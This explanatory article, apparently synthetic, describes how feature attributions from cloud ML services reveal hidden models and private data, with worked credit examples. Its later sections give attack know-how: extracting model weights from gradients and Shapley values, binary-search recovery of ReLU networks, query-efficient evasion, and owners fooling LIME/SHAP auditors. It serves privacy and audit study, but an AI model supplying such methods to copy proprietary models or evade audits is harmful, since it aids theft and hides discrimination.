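# What feature-attribution explanations from machine-learning services reveal about hidden models and private data

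## What a prediction service returns when it explains itself

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a cloud provider hosts a trained model, and customers send it inputs over a network. They get predictions back but never receive the model itself. A lender, for example, can send a loan applicant's income and payment history and receive a credit score. Some services also return a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that prediction.

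Lenders, hospitals and auditors use attributions to find faults in a model and to justify its decisions, and the law may require a company to explain itself, as in the court case over a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But an outsider may also use attributions to learn which features a hidden model relies on, copy the model, tell whose records its developers trained it on, or reconstruct the data of the person whose case they explain. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) collects 57 studies from 2019 to 2024 on this conflict between privacy and explanation. How serious the conflict is depends a good deal on what the service computes and who can see it.

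A program reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface, or API. A prediction API takes an input and returns a prediction, while an explanation API also returns an explanation. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* gives the example of a model that predicts how long a bike ride will take. A request for an explanation returns the predicted number of minutes and, for each feature, a score for how far that feature moved the prediction away from a baseline. The baseline is a reference point that the model's owner chooses, and Google suggests using the median ride.

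### Four ways to score a feature

Suppose a lender's model has three features and computes

score = 600 + 2 × income in thousands − 40 × missed payments + 0 × age

The lender chooses a baseline person with an income of 50 and one missed payment, who scores 600 + 100 − 40 = 660. An applicant with an income of 40 and three missed payments scores 600 + 80 − 120 = 560. The explanation has to account for the 100-point difference.

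The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each feature changes slightly. Writing f for the model, x for the input and xᵢ for its i-th feature, it is

gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

With the credit model, the caller receives 2, −40 and 0 for every applicant, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of coefficients. These are slopes, and they do not add up to the 100-point gap. With an image classifier, the caller receives one slope per pixel, and software usually displays the slopes as a heat map called a saliency map.

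Integrated gradients bring in the baseline, b. The method moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ] dt

The applicant's income is 10 below the baseline, at 2 points each, which gives −20. The applicant has 2 more missed payments than the baseline, at −40 each, which gives −80. Age gets 0. The three numbers sum to −100, and for a smooth model they always sum to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the baseline's. A service approximates the integral with a weighted average over a limited number of steps. The method needs a model that software can differentiate, such as a neural network. For models that contain decision trees, Google Cloud directs customers to Shapley values instead.

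Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. With n features in the full set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

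where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So a Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution, taken over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to applicant.

For the applicant the Shapley values are again −20, −80 and 0, because the order in which features are changed makes no difference in a linear model. Order matters once features interact. Suppose the lender deducted a further 30 points from anyone with an income below 45 and more than two missed payments, so that the applicant scored 530. Reducing income from 50 to 40 would then lower the score by 20 points if missed payments were still at one, and by 50 if they were already at three. Income's Shapley value would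 be the average, −35. The same calculation would give missed payments −95, and the two values would sum to −130, the new gap. Integrated gradients would still give −20 and −80, missing the penalty, because the penalty is a sudden step that doesn't change the slope on either side.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, which means 8 outputs for three features and more than a million for twenty. Services therefore estimate the result, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for doing so. Kernel SHAP samples subsets and needs only the model's predictions, while Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees. Many versions also replace the single baseline with a set of background records and average over them.

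LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no such baseline. It makes up many inputs z in the neighbourhood of x, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results by choosing the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ) ]² + Ω(w)

The sum runs over the made-up inputs, π(z) increases as z gets closer to x, and Ω(w) is a complexity penalty that keeps the list of important features short. The caller receives the weights w. If LIME were fitted to the raw features of the credit model without the penalty, it would return 2, −40 and 0, the same as the gradient.

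Two services can thus return different lists for the same applicant and model, such as 2, −40, 0 and −20, −80, 0. The first list gives the model's slope around the applicant. The second combines information about the model with the applicant's own data, since each entry depends on how far the applicant is from the baseline.

Attribution methods also differ in the access they require. Allana and colleagues class LIME and SHAP as perturbation-based methods, which alter features and measure the effect on the output. They class gradients and integrated gradients as backpropagation-based methods, which run calculations backwards through the model. Anyone with access to a prediction API can run the perturbation-based methods themselves. Computing an exact gradient normally requires access to the model itself, although an outsider can approximate it by changing one feature slightly at a time if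 the service returns precise scores.

A counterfactual explanation returns a nearby input that would have received a different decision, instead of a list of scores. If the lender approved everyone at 600 or above, a counterfactual for the applicant would be the same record with two missed payments rather than three.

A real service returns rougher explanations than the worked example suggests. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that each attribution concerns one prediction and may not reflect the model's overall behaviour, that a different baseline can change the values significantly, and that raising the precision of the approximation can change them "dramatically". An attacker who collects attributions therefore gets estimates, and the model's owner controls how accurate they are.

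### What the large clouds offer

Vertex Explainable AI, Google's service, returns sampled Shapley values, integrated gradients or XRAI, a relative of integrated gradients that scores regions of an image rather than single pixels. It also has an example-based mode, which returns the stored records most similar to the input. Google Cloud notes that these records typically come from the training set, so a caller may receive training data without mounting an attack. Google Cloud deprecated the service on 16 March 2026, will shut it down on 16 March 2027, and recommends the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries instead.

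SageMaker Clarify, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works similarly. The owner of a model attaches an explainer to an endpoint, the network address that receives prediction requests. According to AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, an application sends a record to the endpoint, the explainer calls the model for the predictions it needs, and the application receives the prediction and the attributions together. AWS's *Invoke the endpoint* says the response contains Kernel SHAP values for each record, listed by feature and class. The request can also override the owner's rule for when to explain. So a program with permission to request predictions from an endpoint with an explainer can generally request attributions too. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS's *Clarify availability change* rules out new features and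 points to the SHAP library, which Clarify already runs on.

Microsoft has also moved away from returning explanations with live predictions. Under the first version of its Azure Machine Learning toolkit, a customer could deploy a "scoring explainer" beside a model, and the web service would return predictions and local importance values in one response. Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* gives the code. Microsoft deprecated that toolkit on 31 March 2025 and set the end of support for 30 June 2026, though its *Upgrade deployment endpoints to SDK v2* says existing deployments will keep working. Microsoft now offers the Responsible AI dashboard, a tool for the people who build and review a model. According to Microsoft, the dashboard trains a second, simpler model to imitate the first and applies Tree SHAP to the imitation, so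 errors in the imitation carry over into the explanation. A customer who wants live attributions from Azure can still package a model so that its predict function returns them.

IBM's watsonx.governance works differently because it monitors models that run elsewhere, including on AWS and Azure. According to IBM's *Configuring explainability*, the owner chooses LIME or SHAP, the number of altered inputs per explanation and, for SHAP, the background data. An employee then selects a transaction that the model has processed and requests an explanation. For tabular classifiers, the page shows the three features that contributed most to the prediction and the three that counted most against it. LIME explanations use up to 5,000 nearby data points, according to IBM's *Explaining model transactions*. IBM's catalogue still lists the service, and its *watsonx.governance* page gives no closing date.

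Only authorized users can request these explanations directly from the services. On Google Cloud and AWS, the owner of an endpoint decides which users and programs may call it. Microsoft's dashboard belongs to a customer's workspace. IBM's *watsonx.governance v2 API* specifies that programs must present a token or an API key to use its interface. But a lender can connect a website to its endpoint and display the attributions there, so that anyone who can fill in a loan application can obtain them. The withdrawal of the hosted products changes little, because a lender that follows Google's advice and runs SHAP on its own servers can publish the same numbers. Its own engineers are then responsible for the precision of the values and the limits on use.

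At least one company, the German firm Aleph Alpha, has offered attributions for a large language model. Its reference page, *Explanation*, documents an "explain" endpoint that scores how much each section of a prompt affects each token, or word fragment, of the model's completion. The endpoint uses a perturbation method that *ATMAN* (2023) introduced. The method reduces the model's attention to one piece of the prompt at a time, and Aleph Alpha measures how the probabilities of the completion change. The company's PhariaInference API requires an authentication token. Some other language-model APIs return the probability of each output token, which is a prediction rather than an attribution, but a caller can build an attribution by deleting parts of the prompt and measuring how the probabilities change.

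### Three parties and five paths

IBM's list of transactions shows why it is useful to distinguish three roles. The caller is the person who requests the explanation, who is an employee in IBM's case. The person explained is the customer whose record went into the model. The attacker may be either of them or someone else.

In the credit example, an honest applicant who looks up the reasons for a refusal is both the caller and the person explained. A rival lender that submits invented applications to copy the model is both the caller and the attacker, and the person explained does not exist. A thief who breaks into the lender's archive of past refusals gets explanations of thousands of real people without calling the service, so a limit on the number of queries would hinder the rival but not the thief.

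Researchers often call any attacker who lacks the model's parameters "black-box", which hides these differences. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), object that the term covers both a service that returns a bare yes or no and one that returns a full gradient, although the second reveals far more. They reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, with a cutoff of 2 August 2026. Thirteen concern model extraction, the copying of a hidden model. Nine concern membership inference, deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Four concern the reconstruction of a person's data or of one sensitive attribute. One study covers both extraction and membership inference. Counterfactuals appear in eight of the studies, and Shapley values and raw gradients in six each. Nearly all the evidence comes from tables and images, with little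 so far on text or language models.

Oksuz and colleagues sort the attacks by how the attacker comes to hold the explanation, and find five paths:

1. Target-released. The attacker sends a query to the target, the hidden model under attack, and the service returns the explanation. The rival lender works this way, and so do most of the extraction attacks in the review.

2. Attacker-derived. The service returns only predictions, and the attacker works out an explanation from them. For the credit model, an attacker could ask for the baseline's score (660), then change income alone to 40 (640), then missed payments alone to three (580), then age alone (660). The differences are −20, −80 and 0, the full set of Shapley values from four ordinary predictions. Switching off the explanation API does not close this path.

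3. Secondary disclosure. The service explains a decision to a legitimate recipient, and the explanation later reaches the attacker through sharing, a leak, interception or theft. The attack that researchers tried against Google, Microsoft and IBM platforms takes this path for its final step, after some practice queries of the attacker's own.

4. Privileged access. The attacker uses quantities that normally exist only during training or debugging. An example is an influence score, which measures how much a training record affected the model's predictions.

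5. Released global artifact. The owner publishes a simple model that approximates the hidden one as a whole. Whoever has downloaded it can study it at leisure, and the owner cannot take it back.

The second path is easy in the example because the model is linear and the service returns exact scores. A model with interactions among twenty features would require many more queries. If the lender's website answered only "approved" or "declined", the attacker would have to search for the inputs at which the answer changes.

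### Marginal leakage

An attack that uses explanations and succeeds does not by itself show that the explanations did any harm, because the attacker might have succeeded with predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage as the success of an attack with the explanation minus the success of the same attacker without it:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

A is the attacker and M is a measure of success. The attacker sees the prediction o, has background knowledge K and may send Q queries. The two terms differ only in the explanation e. K includes auxiliary data, which the attacker already has and which resemble the target's data. M depends on the attacker's aim. For copying a model, it could be fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy agrees with the original. For reconstruction, it could be the average error with the sign reversed, because a smaller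 error means more success.

How much an explanation API reveals beyond the predictions can depend heavily on how many queries an attacker can send. An attacker who knows that the credit model is linear and can send it four well-chosen queries gains nothing from the explanation API, because the attributions can be computed from the predictions. An attacker limited to one query learns from the prediction API that the applicant scores 560, and from the explanation API how much each feature contributed to that score. Marginal leakage can therefore be zero at one query budget and large at another, so a study that reports a single budget does not show how leakage varies with the budget.

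One request for SHAP values makes the provider's explainer run the model many times and return a summary of the results, so an attacker who gets one explanation has indirectly used many predictions. A comparison at equal numbers of requests counts the information from those extra runs as part of what the explanation reveals. That seems right if the service limits or bills callers by the request, but less so if it charges for computing time.

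Few published results isolate Δ cleanly, because researchers who add explanations to an attack often improve other parts of it at the same time. Oksuz and colleagues cite a membership attack by Liu and colleagues that uses explanations to decide which parts of an image to blot out, then tracks how the model's confidence falls. It beat older attacks by a wide margin, but so did a version that chose the parts without any explanation. Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with an extraction attack. They trained copies of image classifiers in a single design, once on predictions alone and once on predictions plus attributions. The attributions raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, and up to 9.25 points on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

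## Reading off which features a hidden model uses

An attribution covers one prediction, but a caller who collects many of them can estimate which features matter to the model in general. The usual method drops the signs of the scores and averages the sizes. For m inputs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾ with Shapley values φᵢ, the aggregate score of feature i is

φ̄ᵢ = (1/m) × Σ |φᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾)|

and the caller ranks the features from the largest aggregate to the smallest. Google Cloud recommends aggregating attributions over a whole dataset to understand a model's approximate behaviour. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, report that scientists now use such averages to decide which features to ignore.

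Suppose four people apply to the lender whose model adds 2 points per thousand of income and deducts 40 per missed payment. The baseline person still has an income of 50 and one missed payment.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Attribution of income | Attribution of missed payments | Attribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | −20 | −80 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0 | +60 | +40 | 0 |
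| C | 30 | 1 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 1 | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size | | | 40 | 30 | 0 |

Someone who saw only A's explanation would rank missed payments first, but income ranks first across all four explanations. If the signs were kept, the averages would be +10 and −10, and the two features would look equally important.

In a linear model, a feature's aggregate score is the size of its weight times the average distance between the inputs and the baseline. Income ranks first here because these applicants differ a lot in income. A group with similar incomes and very different payment records would reverse the order. The ranking therefore depends on both the model and the inputs. An attacker who invents applications can control for this by choosing the inputs.

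A rival lender that sees income and missed payments at the top of the ranking and age at zero could use this to decide which data to buy, and may also find the model easier to copy. An auditor would look for age, sex or race near the top. An applicant seeking approval wants to know what to change, and applicant A would learn that missed payments account for 80 of the 100 points lost.

All three could learn much of this from predictions alone. But for a model with 20 features, testing each feature once on each of 100 records takes 2,100 prediction requests, while getting explanations for those records takes 100 requests. So explanations mainly reduce the number of requests, provided that the caller interprets them correctly.

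### What a score of zero proves

Age scores 0 for everyone in the table because its weight is 0. Missed payments also score 0 for C and D, although the model deducts 40 points for each missed payment, because C and D have the same number as the baseline person. Averaging the scores over enough different applicants normally removes this kind of false zero.

Picking a new baseline for each applicant can still hide a feature the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest explaining a refusal with a baseline that matches the applicant on features nobody can change, so that all the credit and blame goes to things the applicant can act on. This is sensible for helping applicants, but if the baseline always has the applicant's own age, age will score 0 in every explanation, however heavily the model relies on it.

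A feature that the model uses can also get a Shapley value of 0, because its effects can cancel. Suppose a fraud model outputs 1 if exactly one of two boxes on a form is ticked and 0 otherwise, and the explanation uses an empty form as the baseline. On a form with both boxes ticked, ticking the left box first raises the output from 0 to 1, and ticking it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. The left box's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 0, and the same is true of the right box.

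In that example, a form with one tick would reveal the dependence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a case in which no genuine record reveals the model's dependence on a feature. Their data points lie on a ring, and the model's output varies with both coordinates around the ring, yet the Shapley value of the first coordinate is exactly 0 at every point on it. This is possible because the calculation combines coordinates from different records, and so runs the model on points off the ring. The researchers chose the model's outputs at those points so that the contributions cancel.

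Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before calculating Shapley values, so that the inputs include combinations that never occur in reality. They prove that if a feature's Shapley value is 0 for every such combination, the model doesn't depend on that feature anywhere among them. They also prove that if a feature's average over shuffled data is small, dropping the feature would change the predictions little. This holds for Kernel SHAP as well as for exact Shapley values. An outsider can send shuffled records to an explanation API, but the result for small averages also requires shuffled background data, which the owner of the service controls.

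Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a broader negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers any method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and which treats features separately when they don't interact. If the model is as flexible as a moderately large neural network, a user who sees an attribution and must decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess.

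The difficulty comes from the baseline, which may be far from the input. Two models can respond in opposite ways to a small change in an applicant's income and still produce the same attribution, because differences in their behaviour further from the input offset this one. This is a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable for the models that companies train. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which is one reason the credit example makes attributions look more informative than they often are.

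The applicant's question is especially easy to answer incorrectly. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes x₁ − x₂² for a person whose x₂ is 4.

If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x₂² is 13, and the Shapley value of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. In both populations, a higher x₂ would lower this person's score, at a rate of 8 points per unit. The positive value in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* means that the person's x₂ compares well with other people's, and a reader who took it as advice to increase x₂ would lose points.

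Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions like this by running the model many times on exactly the change of interest. Anyone with a prediction API can do that, so a caller who gets no explanations may reach a more reliable answer than one who relies on them, though this takes more queries.

### Two definitions for correlated features

To calculate a Shapley value, an explainer has to decide what to feed the model in place of the features it leaves out. When it averages over background data instead of using a single baseline, it has two options. Write x_S for the features it keeps and X for a random record. The marginal version draws the missing features from the background data without regard to x_S:

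v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional version draws them only from records that agree with x_S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The two give the same results if the features are independent. Now suppose the model is f = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0, and both are 1 for the person whose prediction is being explained.

| Features kept | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
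|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it gets the whole point under either definition. If x₂ comes first, the marginal version gives it nothing, since the model doesn't use it, and x₁ gets the point afterwards. The conditional version gives the point to x₂, because x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1. Averaging the two orders gives (1, 0) for the marginal version and (0.5, 0.5) for the conditional version, so the conditional version credits x₂ even though the model never uses it.

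Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for the marginal version. They treat the explanation as a causal question about how a computer program's output would change if someone set one input by hand. Setting one input leaves the others unchanged, even if the real-world facts they represent are correlated. The inventors of SHAP defined it with conditional averages, but their software approximated these with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and warn against attempts to "improve" it. In their tests on linear models, the marginal version came closer to the correct attributions, which are known for such models.

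Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, while the single-baseline version gave them zero. They then added a tiny amount of noise so that no two patients shared a value, which made any one value enough to identify the patient. Whichever feature was considered first therefore received all the credit, and all ten features ended up with identical conditional scores.

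For an outsider who wants to know which columns a model uses, marginal values are therefore the right choice. Kernel SHAP uses them, so SageMaker Clarify's attributions should not have this error. Conditional values instead measure how much each feature reveals about the prediction. A competitor may care about that too, since x₂ would predict the model's decisions just as well as x₁ and might be cheaper to buy. An auditor who mistook conditional values for marginal ones could accuse a lender of using race when its model uses only postcodes. The opposite mistake is also possible, because postcodes may be standing in for race even when race has a marginal score of 0.

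*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using Shapley values to measure feature importance, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

### How a model's owner can mislead an auditor

Marginal values have their own weakness, because the explainer has to query unrealistic inputs. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of house sales. To see what happens without the price, SHAP keeps the size of a large house and fills in prices from other records, including those of small houses. LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, with similar results. A model's owner can learn to recognise such records and answer them differently.

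In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested this with a deliberately racist model. They used data on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The model predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. The researchers combined it with a harmless model that relied on one or two randomly generated decoy features unrelated to race. A detector sent realistic records to the racist model and artificial ones to the harmless model. Real defendants would get racist predictions, while an auditor running LIME or SHAP would mostly see the harmless model's behavior.

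On defendants held back from training, LIME ranked the decoy first in 100% of cases. The decoys worked less well on SHAP, which no longer ranked race first for 84% of defendants with one decoy and 67% with two. Slack and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the rule that Shapley values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features when none stands out. They repeated the experiment on two other datasets, with the following results.

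| Dataset and hidden feature | LIME deceived, one decoy | SHAP deceived, one decoy | SHAP deceived, two decoys | Agreement with the biased model (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime: share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit: gender | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The last column shows how much of the intended bias the owner loses by disguising the model. The versions built to deceive LIME agreed with the openly biased model on every held-out record, but those built to deceive SHAP sometimes misclassified real people's records as artificial and treated those people fairly.

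Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried to make the artificial records more realistic, using generators that learn which feature values occur together. They gave the dishonest owner the same generators, which made the test harder. A generator based on random forests made LIME much harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime, where many features are shares of a population that must add up to 1. SHAP improved less than LIME, and one generator, a neural network, made LIME easier to deceive. They conclude that inspectors need good generators and a legal right to see the training data. An audit would then require the lender to hand over personal records that privacy rules protect.

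*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) instead checks whether the model treats an artificial record like the most similar real ones. The auditor needs only some real records and the model's final decisions. The method detected every attack on the same three datasets without a false alarm, but the auditor has to set a threshold for suspicion. For SHAP, any value from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, only values between 0.11 and 0.12 did, which leaves little room for error when the auditor doesn't know the answer beforehand. On COMPAS, the attack with two decoys lowered the rank correlation between LIME's scores and the features the model really used from 0.31 to 0.10. Discarding the suspicious records and recalculating the explanations restored it to 0.31.

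An owner who supplies the explanations has an easier way to hide a feature's importance than building a detector. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept the model fixed and changed only how they encoded a feature for the explainer. In one case from US census data, age was the most important feature in a prediction of a person's income, but it dropped to fifth place when they grouped ages into 12 equal bands. Merging white and Black people, or white and Asian people, into one category could bring the importance of race close to zero. Analysts routinely group ages and merge small categories, so an auditor would struggle to prove that a lender had done it to hide something.

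An auditor could ignore explanations and compare decisions directly. That would have worked well in the COMPAS experiment, because the disguised model still treated real defendants according to race. But *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out that a provider who knows which records the auditor will use can change those decisions too. For example, if a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the audit tolerates a gap of 20 percentage points, the lender can pass by approving ten more women, which changes 5% of its decisions. The paper proposes a protocol that stops the provider from tailoring its changes to the audited records.

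### Gaming and evasion

An applicant who learns that missed payments matter most may start paying bills on time, which also benefits the lender. But an applicant could also use this knowledge to game the model, for example by overstating an income that the lender doesn't verify. People who can contribute training data may also use a ranking to choose which features to tamper with. *XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) addresses this risk by randomising the order of the top features.

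The best measurements concern evasion, in which an attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with and without explanations in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (2022). With a gradient explanation, they needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the same success rate.

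The reason is that an attacker wants to know which small changes would move the output most, and the gradient contains exactly that information. Without it, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's responses to random changes. For an image with n input values and B random trials, the variance of the estimate is

(n + 1)/B × ‖∇f‖²

where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the true gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a precise estimate takes a great many trials. An explanation that points in roughly the right direction reduces the attacker's dependence on random trials, and with it the variance. The drawback is bias, which grows with the angle between the explanation and the true gradient.

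The size of the advantage depended on the number of queries. When the service returned only its top label, the figures were as follows.

| Queries | Success without an explanation | Success with the gradient | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 61.0% | 59.3 |
| 4,000 | 5.1% | 98.3% | 93.2 |
| 8,000 | 18.6% | 100% | 81.4 |

The last column is the marginal leakage at each budget. It is large at every budget, but it starts to shrink once the attacker without explanations has enough queries to make progress.

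Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, also gave savings of about ten times, though integrated gradients succeeded less often than the plain gradient at each of these budgets. When the service removed the signs from gradient-type explanations, as software often does for a cleaner heatmap, the savings fell to between two and five times. LIME helped only a little. These figures come from 100 images and one classifier, and shouldn't be applied to a credit model with only three slopes to estimate.

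## Recovering a model from its gradients

A rival lender may want a competitor's whole model, not just a list of its main features. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) demonstrated model extraction from predictions alone in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, and their results are a benchmark for what explanations add.

The simplest target is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability:

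f(x) = σ(w · x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here w is the list of weights and β is a constant. A caller who gets the exact probability can undo σ and recover the weighted sum, which gives one linear equation in w and β. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. On the researchers' two-class datasets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

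The credit model has no σ to invert, so the four predictions that were enough to calculate its Shapley values are also enough to recover its weights and constant.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked commercial services run by Amazon and BigML, a smaller machine-learning company. They trained the target models in their own accounts, so they did not copy anyone else's. All four copies matched their targets on every input they tested.

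| Service | Model | Dataset | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Neural networks were harder to copy. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on more than 99.9% of inputs. When the service returned only a class label, extraction took up to 100 times as many queries, though the copies still matched the target on over 99% of the input space.

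### Linear models

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, examined how many fewer queries it takes to extract a model when the service also returns the input gradient. For a linear model, one query is enough, because the gradient is the list of weights, (2, −40, 0) in the credit example. The applicant who scored 560, with an income of 40 and three missed payments, could also work out the constant as 560 − 2 × 40 + 40 × 3 = 600.

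Recovering the weights of a logistic regression takes one more step. Its gradient is the list of weights multiplied by f(x)(1 − f(x)), and the caller knows f(x) from the prediction. If the predicted probability is 0.2, dividing the gradient by 0.16 gives the weights.

Shapley values and integrated gradients reveal a linear model almost as easily. Each attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline:

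φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

A caller who knows the baseline can divide each attribution by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. The applicant's attributions of −20 for income and −80 for missed payments give −20/(40 − 50) = 2 and −80/(3 − 1) = −40. The same division gives 0 for age if the applicant and the baseline person differ in age. If they are the same age, the difference is zero and the caller needs a second explanation with a different age.

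Keeping the baseline secret doesn't protect the model much. Suppose a caller sees an income attribution of −20 for an applicant who earns 40 and +60 for one who earns 80. The attribution rose by 80 while income rose by 40, so the weight is 2, and the baseline income must be 50. If the service averages over background records instead, the same calculation gives the average income in those records, so the caller also learns a statistic about the lender's data.

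Here, explanations save an attacker only a few queries. With 20 features, the attacker needs either 21 precise predictions or one gradient, and few lenders could stop someone from making 21 requests. Explanations matter more if the lender hides its scores and announces only "approved" or "declined". The attributions −20, −80 and 0 sum to −100, so anyone who sees them can work out that the applicant's score is 100 below the baseline's, a difference the lender meant to hide.

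### Networks with one hidden layer

The gradient of a neural network changes from one input to another, so a single query cannot reveal the whole model. Milli and colleagues worked out an exact attack for a small class of networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The target has one hidden layer of h such units:

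f(x) = Σ wᵢ ReLU(Aᵢ · x)

Aᵢ is the list of weights that unit i applies to the input, and wᵢ is the weight of that unit in the output. The unit is active when Aᵢ · x is positive, and it then adds wᵢAᵢ to the gradient. Otherwise it adds nothing. The boundaries where units switch on or off divide the input space into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region.

Take the network

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂)

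At (1, 1) both units are active and the gradient is (2, 3). At (−1, 1) only the unit for x₂ is active, and the gradient is (0, 3). The difference, (2, 0), is exactly what the unit for x₁ contributes. Comparing (1, 1) with (−1, −1) would be less useful, because both units switch off in between and the difference, (2, 3), mixes their weights. The attacker therefore needs pairs of points with only one boundary between them, and finds them by binary search:

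1. Draw a random line through the input space and request the gradient at both ends of a long segment and at its midpoint.
2. If the gradients at the left end and the midpoint differ, keep the left half. Otherwise keep the right half.
3. Continue halving until the remaining piece is so short that it almost certainly contains a single boundary, then subtract the gradient at one end from the gradient at the other.
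4. Resume from that point and look for the next boundary, until there is one difference for each of the h units.

The attacker cannot tell from these differences which side of the boundary a unit is active on. At x₁ = 0, the slope rises by 2 for both 2·ReLU(x₁), from 0 to 2, and 2·ReLU(−x₁), from −2 to 0. The attacker uses predictions to determine the correct side. In the example, the four possible combinations of directions would give 5, 3, 2 or 0 at (1, 1), and the target returns 5. For larger networks, the attacker solves a system of linear equations using 2h predictions.

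The proof assumes that the attacker can choose any input, receives exact gradients and real-valued predictions, and knows how many hidden units there are. It also assumes that the hidden units have no constant terms and that their weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence is impossible when a network has more hidden units than input features, so the theorem does not cover a credit model with three features and 20 hidden units.

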